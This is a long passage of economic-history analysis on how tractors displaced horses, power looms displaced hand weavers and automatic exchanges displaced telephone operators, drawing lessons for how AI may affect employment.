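In 1940 tractors already supplied about 65 per cent of the pulling power on American farms, because the farms that had them were large. But four out of five farms with a tractor also kept draft animals, and only one farm in twenty-two had a tractor and no draft animals, so a farmer looking at neighbouring farms could reasonably have concluded that the two worked best together. Purchases had shifted even earlier, and by the mid-1920s horses accounted for only 15 to 30 per cent of new pulling power in most years.

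Earlier researchers had puzzled over why tractors spread so slowly if they were better, and most found little difference in cost between a tractor and a team. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the price of horses adjusted. After allowing for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half what it had been worth in 1915. The horse's price was capped in the same way as the wage in the freight example. Tractors also lowered horse prices in places that had hardly any of them. In the group of southern states that included Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had halved since 1920. Cheap horses from northern farms and cities delayed the adoption of tractors in the South, and some Californian tractor dealers shipped horses they had taken in part exchange to the South to keep them off the local market.

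### Comparative advantage and the cost of keep

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that machines can make a whole class of workers useless. A worker has a *comparative advantage* in the task where using them means giving up the least other output. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even someone worse than the machine at every task, so there should always be some way for their work to add to total output. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who called it "nonsensical" to predict that machines would have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in all activities.

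The essay applies the law to a farm. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is a ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but each acre it ploughs takes the place of 10 ton-miles of haulage, while each acre the horse ploughs takes the place of only 5, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If the farmer has 3 acres to plough and rents out the tractor's spare time for haulage, putting the horse on one acre frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles.

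The law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that those 10 ton-miles are worth more than the horse's keep. Suppose haulage earns 10 cents a ton-mile after fuel and the horse costs 60 cents a day. The acre it ploughs is worth a dollar, so the farmer keeps the horse. Then lorries become common and haulage earnings fall to 5 cents a ton-mile. The horse's comparative advantage in ploughing is as large as before, but its acre is now worth 50 cents and the farmer is better off selling the horse.

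Cheaper feed could have kept horses in work. Each farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, so every horse that left work released land and pushed down the price of feed. According to the essay, the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. A reader asked in a comment why horses were still replaced if feed fell in price as fast as their work fell in value. The reply was that stabling, vets and the farmer's time did not get cheaper along with the hay. That reply has some support in government estimates, cited by Olmstead and Rhode, that looking after draft animals still took 792 million hours of farm labour in 1944.

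Over a longer period, a horse also had to be worth the cost of raising it. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a mature horse with the cost of rearing a colt to the age of three. They estimate that a lasting 10 per cent fall in this ratio cut the number of colts, relative to the number of horses, by about 7 to 9 per cent. In six important breeding states, registrations of stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) peaked around 1915 and were typically down by more than two-thirds ten years later. Breeders were then producing far fewer animals than farms needed as replacements. For the most part, farms kept working the horses they had without replacing them, and the average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935.

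### Horses and people

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in his chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He argued that computers would first reduce and then eliminate the need for people who work by following specific instructions, as tractors had done with horses. He expected lower wages to delay this only for a while. Cutting a horse's oats could postpone its replacement by a tractor, but rations can be cut only so far and tractors keep improving. Leontief (1979) had already argued in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that even a drastic general wage cut would only delay the replacement of workers by machines.

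Leontief's forecast has held up poorly so far. In 1982 he saw unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next, but American unemployment then fell. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) lists several later periods when it was 5.5 per cent or lower, though it also credits Leontief with expecting inequality to rise. A defender can say that the computers of 1982, like early tractors, were good at only a few tasks, and that the forecast can't be tested until a machine can substitute for workers generally. That may be so, but it leaves open when the warning would apply. It is more useful to ask which differences between people and horses would still matter once such a machine existed.

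Unlike horses, people can learn a new job and use the machine. When British Railways tried out small electric vehicles in 1952, Charlie Pulford of Hull gave up his horse, Tiny, but kept his job and drove one of the vehicles. Even so, a railway official estimated the saving in manpower at 30 to 60 per cent, and the stables no longer needed grooms and farriers. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, bases the case for optimism mainly on this difference between people and horses. New technology raises what a farmer can produce, but a horse cannot drive a tractor. Tabarrok adds that people and AI are imperfect substitutes, meaning that an AI may be worth a thousand people at one task and two at another, whereas engines were better than horses by roughly the same factor at everything.

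The tractor's history does not fit that last claim well. For its first two decades, the tractor could plough well but could not cultivate row crops, so the number of horses an engine could replace varied enormously from task to task. Horses and engines became close substitutes only after engineers had worked on the tractor's shortcomings, so a technology that is an imperfect substitute today may become a closer one.

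*Learning (more) from horse employment history* offers a small model of what it would take for people to keep pace. Investors can fund equipment that people use or robots that work alone. When robots improve faster, money moves towards them, and each person ends up with less equipment. If equipment receives a third of the income from work that people do with it, wages fall unless the technology people use improves at least a third as fast as the robots do. With robots improving by 10 per cent a year and the technology people use by 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year. Training people to use the machines helps in this model, but it does not settle whether wages fall, because that depends on how the two rates of improvement compare.

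People can also own the machines, which protected the farm families that managed to buy land and tractors. Leontief described an Iowa farm family whose income from manual work, at the going hourly wage, was probably no higher than fifty years before, but who lived much better because they owned the equipment. *Automation and Job Loss* replies that this family was one of the few left. Agriculture employed 25 to 30 per cent of American workers in the 1930s and 2 or 3 per cent in 1982, so roughly nine in ten of the neighbours had gone.

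Unlike horses, workers can vote. Leontief joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress would have found the money to put 20 million of them out to pasture, perhaps through the military budget. British railway horses did have something close to political support. In Northampton in 1954, a local businessman and two animal charities raised £540 from the public within weeks to buy nine horses that the railway was replacing with lorries. The horses retired to a farm rather than going back to work. By contrast, a railway manager told traffic commissioners in 1936 that Birmingham's council strongly supported replacing horses with motors. For people, Leontief proposed shorter hours and public income support, which would also protect incomes more than jobs.

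Finally, people, unlike horses, are also customers. Tabarrok expects the owners of AI to spend their gains on things people make, since automated goods become so cheap that little money goes on them. Horses did not choose what to buy, but feeding them was a large part of the demand for crops. Farm horses and mules ate the produce of about 22 per cent of American cropland between 1880 and 1920, and horses in cities and mines ate another 5 per cent. When that demand disappeared, farmers used the land for food and fibre instead, and Olmstead and Rhode think the extra supply almost certainly pushed down crop and livestock prices, even for farmers who did not use tractors. Displaced workers also spend less, so Tabarrok's argument depends on the owners of the machines wanting enough of what people make. He allows that it could fail, for example if people came to spend most of their money on status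 goods in virtual worlds that only AI could produce.

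## Weavers and factory workers in the textile industry

Textile workers lost their jobs in two ways. In Britain, machine spinning created a boom in hand weaving, which weaving machines then ended. In American cotton mills, machines kept raising each worker's output without replacing workers entirely, and employment fell once lower prices no longer increased cloth sales much.

### How machine spinning created the boom

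Spinners twist raw cotton into yarn, and weavers interlace the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Machines cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780 and 300 hours by 1795. Weavers still worked at home on handlooms, so weaving became the bottleneck.

Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and many former hand spinners took it up. The number of hand weavers in the British cotton industry rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. Cotton workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but the protests soon stopped because people who had lost their jobs could find work as weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson quote two historians who thought this experience led many economists of the time to expect every new machine to be just as painless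 for workers.

Weavers' pay rose too. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, measures it from contemporary reports of weekly earnings and, separately, from the price of printer's cloth, a standard cotton sold in 29-yard pieces. The second method subtracts the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's other costs from the price of a piece, then multiplies the remainder by the two or so pieces that a good weaver made in a week. Both methods give similar results. A Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer in 1768, and weavers' pay was still roughly the same as labourers' in the late 1780s. Weavers' earnings surged in the late 1790s and stayed above labourers' for about 20 years, reaching two or three times as much at the height of the boom.

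### Why a slower loom could pay

In 1784, the clergyman Edmund Cartwright suggested to some gentlemen from Manchester that somebody should mechanise weaving, as others had mechanised spinning. He knew nothing about machinery then, and he spent about £30,000 trying to do it without ever producing a profitable loom. William Horrocks of Stockport began working on the problem in 1795 and patented the first commercially successful design in 1803.

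Horrocks's 1803 loom was much slower than a good hand weaver. Each pass of the shuttle, which carries yarn through the lengthwise threads on the loom, is called a pick. A good hand weaver made 100 picks a minute while weaving but spent about a third of the working day setting up and mending broken threads, so the average was 65. Allen puts the loom's equivalent average at 35.

The power loom could compete because mills used labour differently. Mills ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked for about nine and a half. In 1803 another Stockport inventor, Thomas Johnson, patented a dressing machine that coated the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom, a job that hand weavers had to stop weaving to do. With the dressing machine, one mill weaver and an assistant could run two looms. In a 12-hour day, two looms at 35 picks a minute made about 50,000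 picks, compared with about 37,000 for a hand weaver. Mill weavers were also mostly women, who earned about 11 shillings a week in 1818, whereas hand weavers had earned 20 shillings in 1806.

Allen tests whether this was enough by calculating the return on a mill with 100 looms, which cost about £4,500 to build. The return is the interest rate at which ten years of profits would just repay that cost, and investors at the time expected 10 to 15 per cent. At the prices of 1800 to 1814, a mill with dressing machines would have returned 10 per cent at 36 picks a minute and 15 per cent at 38. At 30 picks it would have lost money. Horrocks's loom, at 35, was therefore close to the slowest that anyone would have bought. Without the dressing machine, a mill using Horrocks's loom could not have covered its running costs.

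Allen then asks what would have happened if weavers had earned only a labourer's pay. Competition would have lowered the price of a piece of printer's cloth from 279 pence to 249 (there were 240 pence to the pound). At 35 picks a minute, a loom took about 42 hours to weave a piece, so a mill running 72 hours a week made about 8,600 pieces a year. The 30-pence difference on each piece came to about £1,080 a year, more than the roughly £900 profit needed for a 15 per cent return. By this rough calculation, the mill's entire profit was due to the high pay of the hand weavers it competed with.

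If weavers had earned a labourer's pay, a loom would have had to run at about 64 picks a minute to be worth buying, even with the dressing machine. In Allen's account, loom builders did not reach that speed until 1822, and did so partly through experience with looms already in use. He concludes that without the boom in weavers' pay, the power loom might never have been invented. His calculations better support a long delay, because at least some inventors were willing to lose money. Cartwright had already spent a fortune on looms without earning anything from them.

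Once mills were using the loom, its effective speed rose from 35 picks a minute to about 76 with a design that Richard Roberts patented in 1822, about 100 by 1836, 130 in the early 1840s and 200 by 1860. The boom in edge work had made the loom worth buying while it was still inferior, and it improved while mills were making money with it. In the hypothetical freight business, by contrast, the delivery machine simply arrived one day.

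Ulster's linen industry is a useful test of how pay affects automation. Power looms built for cotton could weave linen with minor changes, and by the 1840s they had put most of Britain's cotton hand weavers out of business. Yet Irish weavers still made linen by hand for about a shilling a day. The Famine then cut the population, wages rose in the 1850s, and power looms spread. This is good evidence that low pay delays the adoption of a machine that already exists. It is weaker evidence about how pay affects invention, since linen manufacturers could buy looms that other people had developed.

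### Pay fell long before employment

Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce estimates of employment, pay and looms in the British cotton industry:

| Year | Hand weavers | Hand weavers' weekly pay (pence) | Power looms | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | few | 90,000 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | 2,400 | 107,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 | 126,000 |
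| 1831 | 240,000 | 75 (in 1830) | – | 187,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | – | at least 100,000 | 208,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | – | 331,000 |

Hand weavers' pay rose before a commercially viable power loom appeared in 1803. Between 1806 and 1820, their pay fell by 59 per cent while their number grew by 30 per cent. Employment stayed near its peak for about another decade, then fell by five-sixths between 1831 and 1850. These employment figures are rough, and the decline may have started a few years later than the table suggests, since a history of the industry published in 1835 gives the number of hand weavers in 1834 as 250,000.

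The power loom probably did not cause most of the early fall in pay. By about 1820 a loom was roughly as fast as a good hand weaver. If it ran 72 hours a week and the weaver worked 47.5, it did the work of about one and a half weavers. On those hours, the 14,150 looms of 1820 did the work of about 21,000 hand weavers, or 9 per cent of the total number. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a historian who puts the loom's advantage as high as 7.5 to 1, but that figure is for the mid-1820s, after pay had more than halved.

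New weavers entering the trade better explain the first years of falling pay. When pay falls while the number of workers rises, the supply of workers is usually growing faster than demand for them. Weaving was easy to enter, and the high earnings of the 1790s had attracted people to it. Payments for weaving muslin, a fine cotton, were already falling at Bolton after 1800, before Horrocks patented his loom. Printer's cloth paid well for longer, which may be why historians date the weavers' "golden age" differently. Acemoglu and Johnson put it at about 1780 to 1800, while Allen finds that high earnings lasted until about 1814.

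The power loom is a more convincing cause after 1820. At the speed of Roberts's design, the 100,000 looms of 1833 could do the work of about 177,000 good hand weavers working their old hours. The number of hand weavers held up as long as it did partly because cloth sales were growing and partly because looms could not weave every kind of cloth equally well. Looms wove coarse calico first, then medium grades such as printer's cloth, and only later finer weaves.

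In 1817 the economist David Ricardo rejected an argument that machinery could reduce demand for labour, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book explaining that he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think that the distress of the hand weavers probably persuaded him, although nobody has found out exactly when this happened. He changed his mind about ten years before the number of weavers began to fall, which suggests that he had noticed their pay rather than their numbers.

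### Why weavers stayed

By 1820, cotton factory workers earned about a quarter more than hand weavers, yet the number of hand weavers did not fall for another decade. Some historians attribute this to the weavers' independence. Weavers at home chose their own hours and worked with their families, with children winding bobbins and older sons and daughters running extra looms. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that a man who went into a mill fell to the status of a servant. Conditions in the mills and the surrounding towns were also bad.

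Weavers also had few other jobs to move to. Between 1806 and 1820, the cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs, while there were 240,000 hand weavers by 1820. The factories mostly hired women and children. Spinning, the most closely related trade, already used machines, and no other industry was growing quickly enough to employ large numbers of weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson add that the enclosure of common land had probably made it hard to return to farming.

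Factories added another 61,000 jobs between 1820 and 1831, but the estimated number of hand weavers did not change. Weavers may have refused the factory jobs, or employers may have preferred to hire other people, and the evidence does not clearly show which. Either way, the weavers were like the workers in the freight example who have poor alternatives. Their pay had to fall a long way before they left.

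Falling rates may also have led to further cuts. Manufacturers paid weavers by the piece, and many weavers responded to lower rates by working longer. A weaver in the good years reportedly worked four days a week, while one in the 1830s might work 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. The extra cloth would have pushed prices down further.

Weavers also had loom costs, which fell much less than their earnings. A family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. Loom rent and repairs took about 5 shillings a week in 1814 and 4 in 1833, so the amount left for food, clothing and other needs fell from almost 47 shillings to less than 8. Gross earnings alone therefore understate how badly off weavers were.

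### Objections to the wage explanation

Cartwright's loom is a problem for the claim that high pay led to invention. He built it in the mid-1780s and spent heavily on it in the late 1780s, when by Allen's own figures weavers on most cloth earned no more than labourers. Horrocks, too, started work in 1795, just before the surge in pay. Cartwright had noticed that spinners had machines and weavers did not. Allen can reply that most of the work of invention lies in turning an idea into a machine that covers its costs. That is reasonable, but it means high pay explains only when a poor loom became good enough to sell. Inventors were working on looms in the first place because of the bottleneck in weaving.

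Allen argues that high wages and cheap energy explain why the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain, and that in spinning, the rising cost of women's labour made the first machines worth inventing. Humphries and Schneider dispute the claim about spinning in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, using records of spinners' output and pay from business accounts, poor-relief records, spinning schools and diaries. They find that spinners' pay was low and did not rise much before the machines appeared. They also show that several of the earlier estimates behind Allen's series came from pamphlets that promoted one branch of the cloth trade over another.

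In his reply, *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) agrees that most spinners earned little, but argues that they worked part-time, about 40 per cent of full hours, and that Humphries and Schneider do not know how long their spinners worked. Many of the recorded spinners were also pupils or people on poor relief, who were probably slower than average. As an independent check, he uses an 1899 American government study that reconstructed how long old hand methods had taken. By its figures, making a pound of cotton yarn from raw cotton took 2.07 days, the same as his earlier estimate.

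Someone buying a spinning machine cares about the cost of labour per pound of yarn, and a part-time spinner can earn very little in a week while still being expensive per pound. Allen's reply is persuasive on that point. His account of the timing is weaker, because it depends on pay having risen before the machines were invented. In their rejoinder, Humphries and Schneider object that he dropped the highest point in his series, 12 pence a day in the early 1760s, without explanation. But their own data cannot show when pay rose either, because before 1730 they have on average fewer than four observations of wool spinners' pay per decade.

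The dispute matters for forecasting because spinning was an earlier case of mass replacement in the same industry. If Humphries and Schneider are right, hundreds of thousands of women lost their work to machines without their pay rising first, and the rise in weavers' pay would have been an unusual early sign of replacement.

Another objection is that mill owners wanted cheap and obedient workers more than they wanted to save labour. Jane Humphries has argued that factories developed so that employers could use lower-paid women and children under supervision. An older argument holds that factories gave owners control over the pace and length of the working day. Allen accepts much of this for the power loom. His explanation of why a slow loom was profitable depends on longer hours and on women who earned less than hand weavers. The loom's profitability therefore depended on the gap between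 the two groups' pay, which a fall in women's wages would have widened just as a rise in hand weavers' earnings did.

Judy Stephenson (2018) argues in *Mistaken wages* that the day rates Allen uses for London building workers were not wages and were well above what the workers earned. Her evidence bears mainly on whether Britain as a whole had high wages. It does little to weaken the case of the weavers, which rests on a comparison with labourers in Lancashire. If Lancashire labourers' pay were also overstated, the weavers' advantage during the boom would have been even larger than Allen thinks.

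### Factory workers and saturated demand

Mills that replaced hand weavers became large employers, and later improvements to their machines did not immediately reduce the number of jobs. According to Bessen, by 1902 an American weaver tended seven or eight power looms and made more than 25 times as much cloth an hour as a hand weaver had a century earlier. He attributes much of the saving in labour to the skills weavers acquired rather than to new inventions. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the hours needed to make the cloth more than tripled.

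In the twentieth century, the same kind of progress came with falling employment. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, investigates why, using American data on cotton textiles from 1810, steel from 1860 and motor vehicles from 1910. He measures output in yards of cloth, tons of steel and number of vehicles, and adds net imports to calculate consumption per person. He calculates output per hour using the number of production workers and the hours they worked.

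Bessen then fits a curve that relates consumption per person to output per hour. He assumes that the values people place on different uses of a product, such as clothes and draperies, follow a lognormal distribution, in which most uses are worth a modest amount and a few are worth far more. He also assumes that competition keeps prices roughly in line with wages divided by output per hour, so the slope of the curve at any point gives the price elasticity of demand. The assumption about prices holds well for cotton but less well for steel after 1974, when energy and materials became much more expensive.

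Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, calls the resulting elasticities very rough, but the change in each industry is large:

| Industry | Growth in output per hour | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.9% a year, 1820–1995 | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 2.4% a year, 1860–1982 | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 1.4% a year, 1910–2007 | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

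If a better machine cuts both the labour needed to make a yard of cloth and its price by 10 per cent, the effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand. At the elasticity of 1810, sales rise by about 25 per cent and total hours of work by about 13 per cent. At the elasticity of 1995, sales hardly change and hours fall by 10 per cent. Faster progress therefore creates jobs more quickly while demand is elastic, but it also means demand stops responding to lower prices sooner.

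Economists had often attributed the decline of manufacturing employment to rising incomes, because richer households spend a smaller share of their money on necessities such as clothing. Bessen objects that this does not explain why people bought so much more cloth in the nineteenth century, and that prices changed far more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose about thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight-hundredfold. However, his main estimates cannot separate the effects of income and price, because he treats a rise in wages and an equal proportional fall in price as having the same effect on demand.

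To test whether the curve explains employment, Bessen multiplies fitted consumption by population and divides by output per worker. Without correcting for imports, he estimates 336,000 textile production workers in 1950 (the actual number was 350,000) and 134,000 in 1995 (actual 120,000). For steel in 1950, he estimates 514,000 (actual 550,000).

These matches are weaker evidence than they look. Bessen fitted the curve to the whole period, including the years when demand levelled off, so the fit does not show that someone in 1900 could have forecast the decline. Consumption and output per hour also rose together for most of the period, and a flexible curve can fit two such series closely even if something else explains part of the relationship. To check whether swings in demand distort his estimates, Bessen replaces measured productivity with the passage of time. The cotton and steel predictions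 barely change, but the match for vehicles is looser.

Saturation was not the only cause of job losses in cotton textiles. American production jobs in the industry fell from 350,000 in 1950 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes 71 per cent of that decline to productivity growth that demand did not offset. For 1995 to 2011, when jobs fell from 120,000 to 16,000, the figure is only 35 per cent. In those years foreign competition destroyed much of the American clothing industry, which had been the mills' main customer. Imports of cloth itself were still small, at about 9 per cent of domestic production in 2005. Tracking only the mills' productivity and direct competitors would therefore have missed the main cause of the final collapse.

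Bessen tests his explanation by comparing computer use and employment growth inside and outside manufacturing, because demand for manufactured goods should by now be less elastic than demand for most services. Across 227 industries between 1984 and 2007, average computer use was associated with employment growth about 1 percentage point a year faster outside manufacturing and about 3 points a year slower within it. When he controls for lasting differences between industries, computer use is associated with slower growth in both groups, though the slowdown is still larger in manufacturing. When he instead predicts computer use from how sedentary an industry's jobs were in 1977, the gap between the groups is no longer statistically significant. The test gives his explanation only limited support.

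The saturation account applies only when people still do part of the work. Of 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen finds that only elevator operators disappeared largely because of automation. He limits his conclusions about AI to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace whole occupations. Complete replacement also looks rarer when a census uses broader categories. A census that counted all weavers together would have put hand weavers and the women who ran power looms in one surviving occupation. Total employment in the British cotton industry rose only slightly, from 366,000 workers in 1820 to 371,000 in 1850, while the number of hand weavers fell from 240,000 to 40,000.

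## Telephone operators and automatic exchanges

American telephone operators lost their jobs suddenly, town by town, as the Bell System converted to automatic exchanges between 1919 and 1978. Yet the country had more operators around 1970 than ever before.

### How a manual exchange worked

Before telephone exchanges were automated, operators had to connect each caller's line to the right one. Every subscriber's line ended at a switchboard in a local exchange. When a light showed that a caller was waiting, an "A" operator asked for the number. Sometimes she could plug a cord into the other line herself, but usually she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the person at the other end. A call to another exchange might need a third operator in between. The A operator also timed calls and wrote out the billing tickets. Other operators handled long-distance calls, looked up numbers or dealt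 with faults.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that operators' work grew faster than the number of subscribers. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 100 subscribers have 4,950 and 45,000 have just over a billion. As a city grew, operators had to reach more sockets, learn more exchange names and pass more calls through other exchanges. An internal AT&T memorandum of 1930 warned that if growth continued, the company would soon need most of the young women it considered suitable for the job.

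The work grew more slowly than the square of the number of subscribers, because people call only a few of the numbers they could. Between 1902 and 1927, the number of telephones in the United States rose almost eightfold, calls rose about sixfold and the industry's workforce rose nearly fivefold. Involving a second operator, called a B operator, added only about 4 seconds of work to the roughly 14 that the A operator spent on a call, because at busy times an A operator could connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. But national totals include thousands of small towns, and the difficulty was greatest in big cities. Between 1912 and 1922, before automatic exchanges had spread far, the industry's workforce grew by about 70 per cent and the number of telephones by 64 per cent.

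Feigenbaum and Gross used census records to count about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. Daugherty, writing for History.com, gives higher figures of 178,000 and 235,000 for women alone. Both counts rise by about a third over the decade. In 1920, AT&T was the largest employer in the country, and about half its workers were operators.

### From invention to the first Bell dial telephones

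Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. The local operator was allegedly married to a competitor and diverting his calls. In the system that developed from his invention, each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange to connect the two telephones.

Small companies bought automatic exchanges before AT&T did. About 6,000 independent telephone companies started up within three years after Bell's patents expired in 1894, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. They mostly served small towns and rural areas, where paying operators to work through the night was expensive. But two decades after automatic exchanges were invented, only about 300,000 of 11 million subscribers had automatic service, Gizmodo reports.

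AT&T began experimenting with automatic exchanges in 1902, but its pilot systems neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. Its engineers studied the independents' exchanges in 1904 and tested equipment almost continuously from 1907. Operators were already fast and accurate, and the machines took another decade to match them.

In 1917, AT&T's engineers recommended automatic switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges, and keeping operators in smaller cities with one exchange. They expected the machines to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent. The first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of Bell System telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The Depression slowed installation in the late 1930s, and limits on the use of copper during the Second World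 War almost stopped it. The last conversion took place on Santa Catalina Island, off California, on 4 June 1978.

### Why one task took so long to automate

AT&T was slow to automate even though it had money, its own factory and long experience testing automatic switches. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that this was partly because nearly everything else in the business depended on how operators connected calls.

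In a city with several telephone exchanges, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial could send only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits on the dial. To reach Main 1234, a caller could dial M, A, I and then 1234, which the exchange received as 624-1234. Without this small change, automatic service in large cities might not have been possible.

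Preparing to convert a manual exchange to an automatic one took two or three years, although technicians could make the final switch in a few minutes. Customers needed new telephones and directories. Exchanges needed other ways to monitor calls, help callers in difficulty and handle emergencies, because an A operator no longer answered every call. Engineers had to build equipment that could pass calls between automatic and manual exchanges. Some exchanges needed new buildings, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

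Automatic switching also shifted some of the operators' work to customers, much as cash machines and travel websites later shifted work to them. Milton Mueller, a public policy professor quoted by Gizmodo, says it "meant the customer was actually doing work". Bell had wanted to make telephoning as easy as possible, and some subscribers were annoyed at having to dial. Telephone companies used newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach people how.

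Most customers gained little from dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that it saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Prices typically rose after a conversion, because AT&T used the cost of the equipment to justify higher rates to regulators. In the hypothetical freight business, automation created work by making the product cheaper. Automatic exchanges did not lower prices, so growth in telephone use must have had other causes.

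Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how links between tasks can block automation. A company has several activities, each with its own task, and one task shared by all of them. Automating a task lowers costs, but so does using the same technology, manual or automatic, for an activity's own task and the shared one. Suppose an activity costs 100 before either saving, automating one of its two tasks saves 10, and matching technology saves 15. The cost is 85 if people do both tasks, 90 if a machine does only the shared one, and 65 if machines do both. Replacing only the operators, who do the shared task, would raise costs even if the machines were free. Automating everything would be worthwhile, but only if the company could afford the larger investment.

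Another possible explanation is that operators' jobs combined tasks, such as timing calls and writing tickets, that AT&T could not easily separate. Feigenbaum and Gross reject this because AT&T did give those tasks to other workers when it automated switching. Their evidence is weaker on how much of the early delay came from links with the rest of the business and how much from poor machines. AT&T's trials before 1917 found problems with the machines. The independents' experience suggests that the links mattered most in large networks, since a town with one exchange did not need exchange names and had less to reorganise.

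Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that similar links could slow the adoption of AI. In AT&T's case, those links explain the first 30 years of delay better than the 59 years between the Norfolk and Catalina conversions, because the company knew how to convert an exchange by 1919.

### Why small towns waited

The later delay depended mainly on the size of each town. If the cost of manual switching grows with the square of the number of subscribers, as Feigenbaum and Gross assume, a town with a tenth as many subscribers saves only about a hundredth as much by automating. The real difference was probably smaller, since calls did not grow nearly that fast, but larger cities did tend to convert earlier, which is consistent with larger savings there. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least partly converted, compared with 79 per cent of the next 50,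 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of the rest.

Independent telephone companies installed automatic exchanges in small places first, which complicates this explanation. A small exchange might need an operator on duty all night to connect a handful of calls, so a machine could be worthwhile there even though switching was simple. Exchange size therefore explains the order of AT&T's conversions better than it explains whether automation could be profitable in a small town.

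AT&T's regulated monopoly may also have contributed to the delay, since a company without competitors may have little reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged AT&T to buy equipment, because it could use the investment to ask for higher prices. Automation took at least as long in Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal services ran the telephones. Both countries opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain's last manual exchange closed in 1976 and Australia's in 1991. This suggests that American regulation was not the main cause of the delay. It does not show whether competition would have sped up automation, because none of the three systems had much competition.

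Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that AT&T converted cities because young women in general were hard to hire. The share of young women who were working did not rise significantly before a conversion, but the share working as telephone operators rose by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.2 percent. Operators' work therefore grew rapidly before automation, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected with keypunch operators. In the telephone case, that growth was part of the reason for automating.

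### What happened when a city converted

To measure how conversion affected jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross needed to know when each city converted. AT&T had no complete list, so they combined a company document on large cities with local newspaper reports, reading more than 26,000 pages. They matched the dates to full census records for 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940. Their main analysis covers about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually converted all at once. Of these, 261 had converted by 1940.

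They used an event study, which lines up observations by years before or after an event. For each city that converted, they measured how the number of operators changed afterward and compared this with changes in other cities over the same years. They allowed for permanent differences between cities and for different trends in larger and smaller ones. Before conversion, young women's employment, marriage and schooling had been changing in similar ways in both groups of cities, which makes the comparison more credible.

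The number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as telephone operators grew moderately until their city converted to automatic exchanges. It then fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 per cent, which removed nearly 2 per cent of the jobs held by this group. Because up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, many more young women would have passed through those jobs than held them at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have closed off entry-level work for 10 to 15 per cent of the cohorts that had relied on it most.

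Local managers' decisions partly determined when a city converted to automatic exchanges. The Massachusetts mill towns of Lawrence and Lowell are ten miles apart, but Lawrence converted in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939. Operators in the two towns faced the same technology but lost their work more than 14 years apart.

#### Existing operators

Individual operators were hard to trace because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch, where relatives had linked women's census records from before and after marriage. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared these operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not converted.

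Ten years later, operators in converted cities were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators in the telephone industry. Many would have left by then even without a conversion. Women over 25 did worst, because they were the most likely to have stayed in the job otherwise. They were 12 to 14 points less likely to be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Across all ages, those who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The census did not record wages until 1940, so this result uses typical pay in each occupation, not what the women earned.

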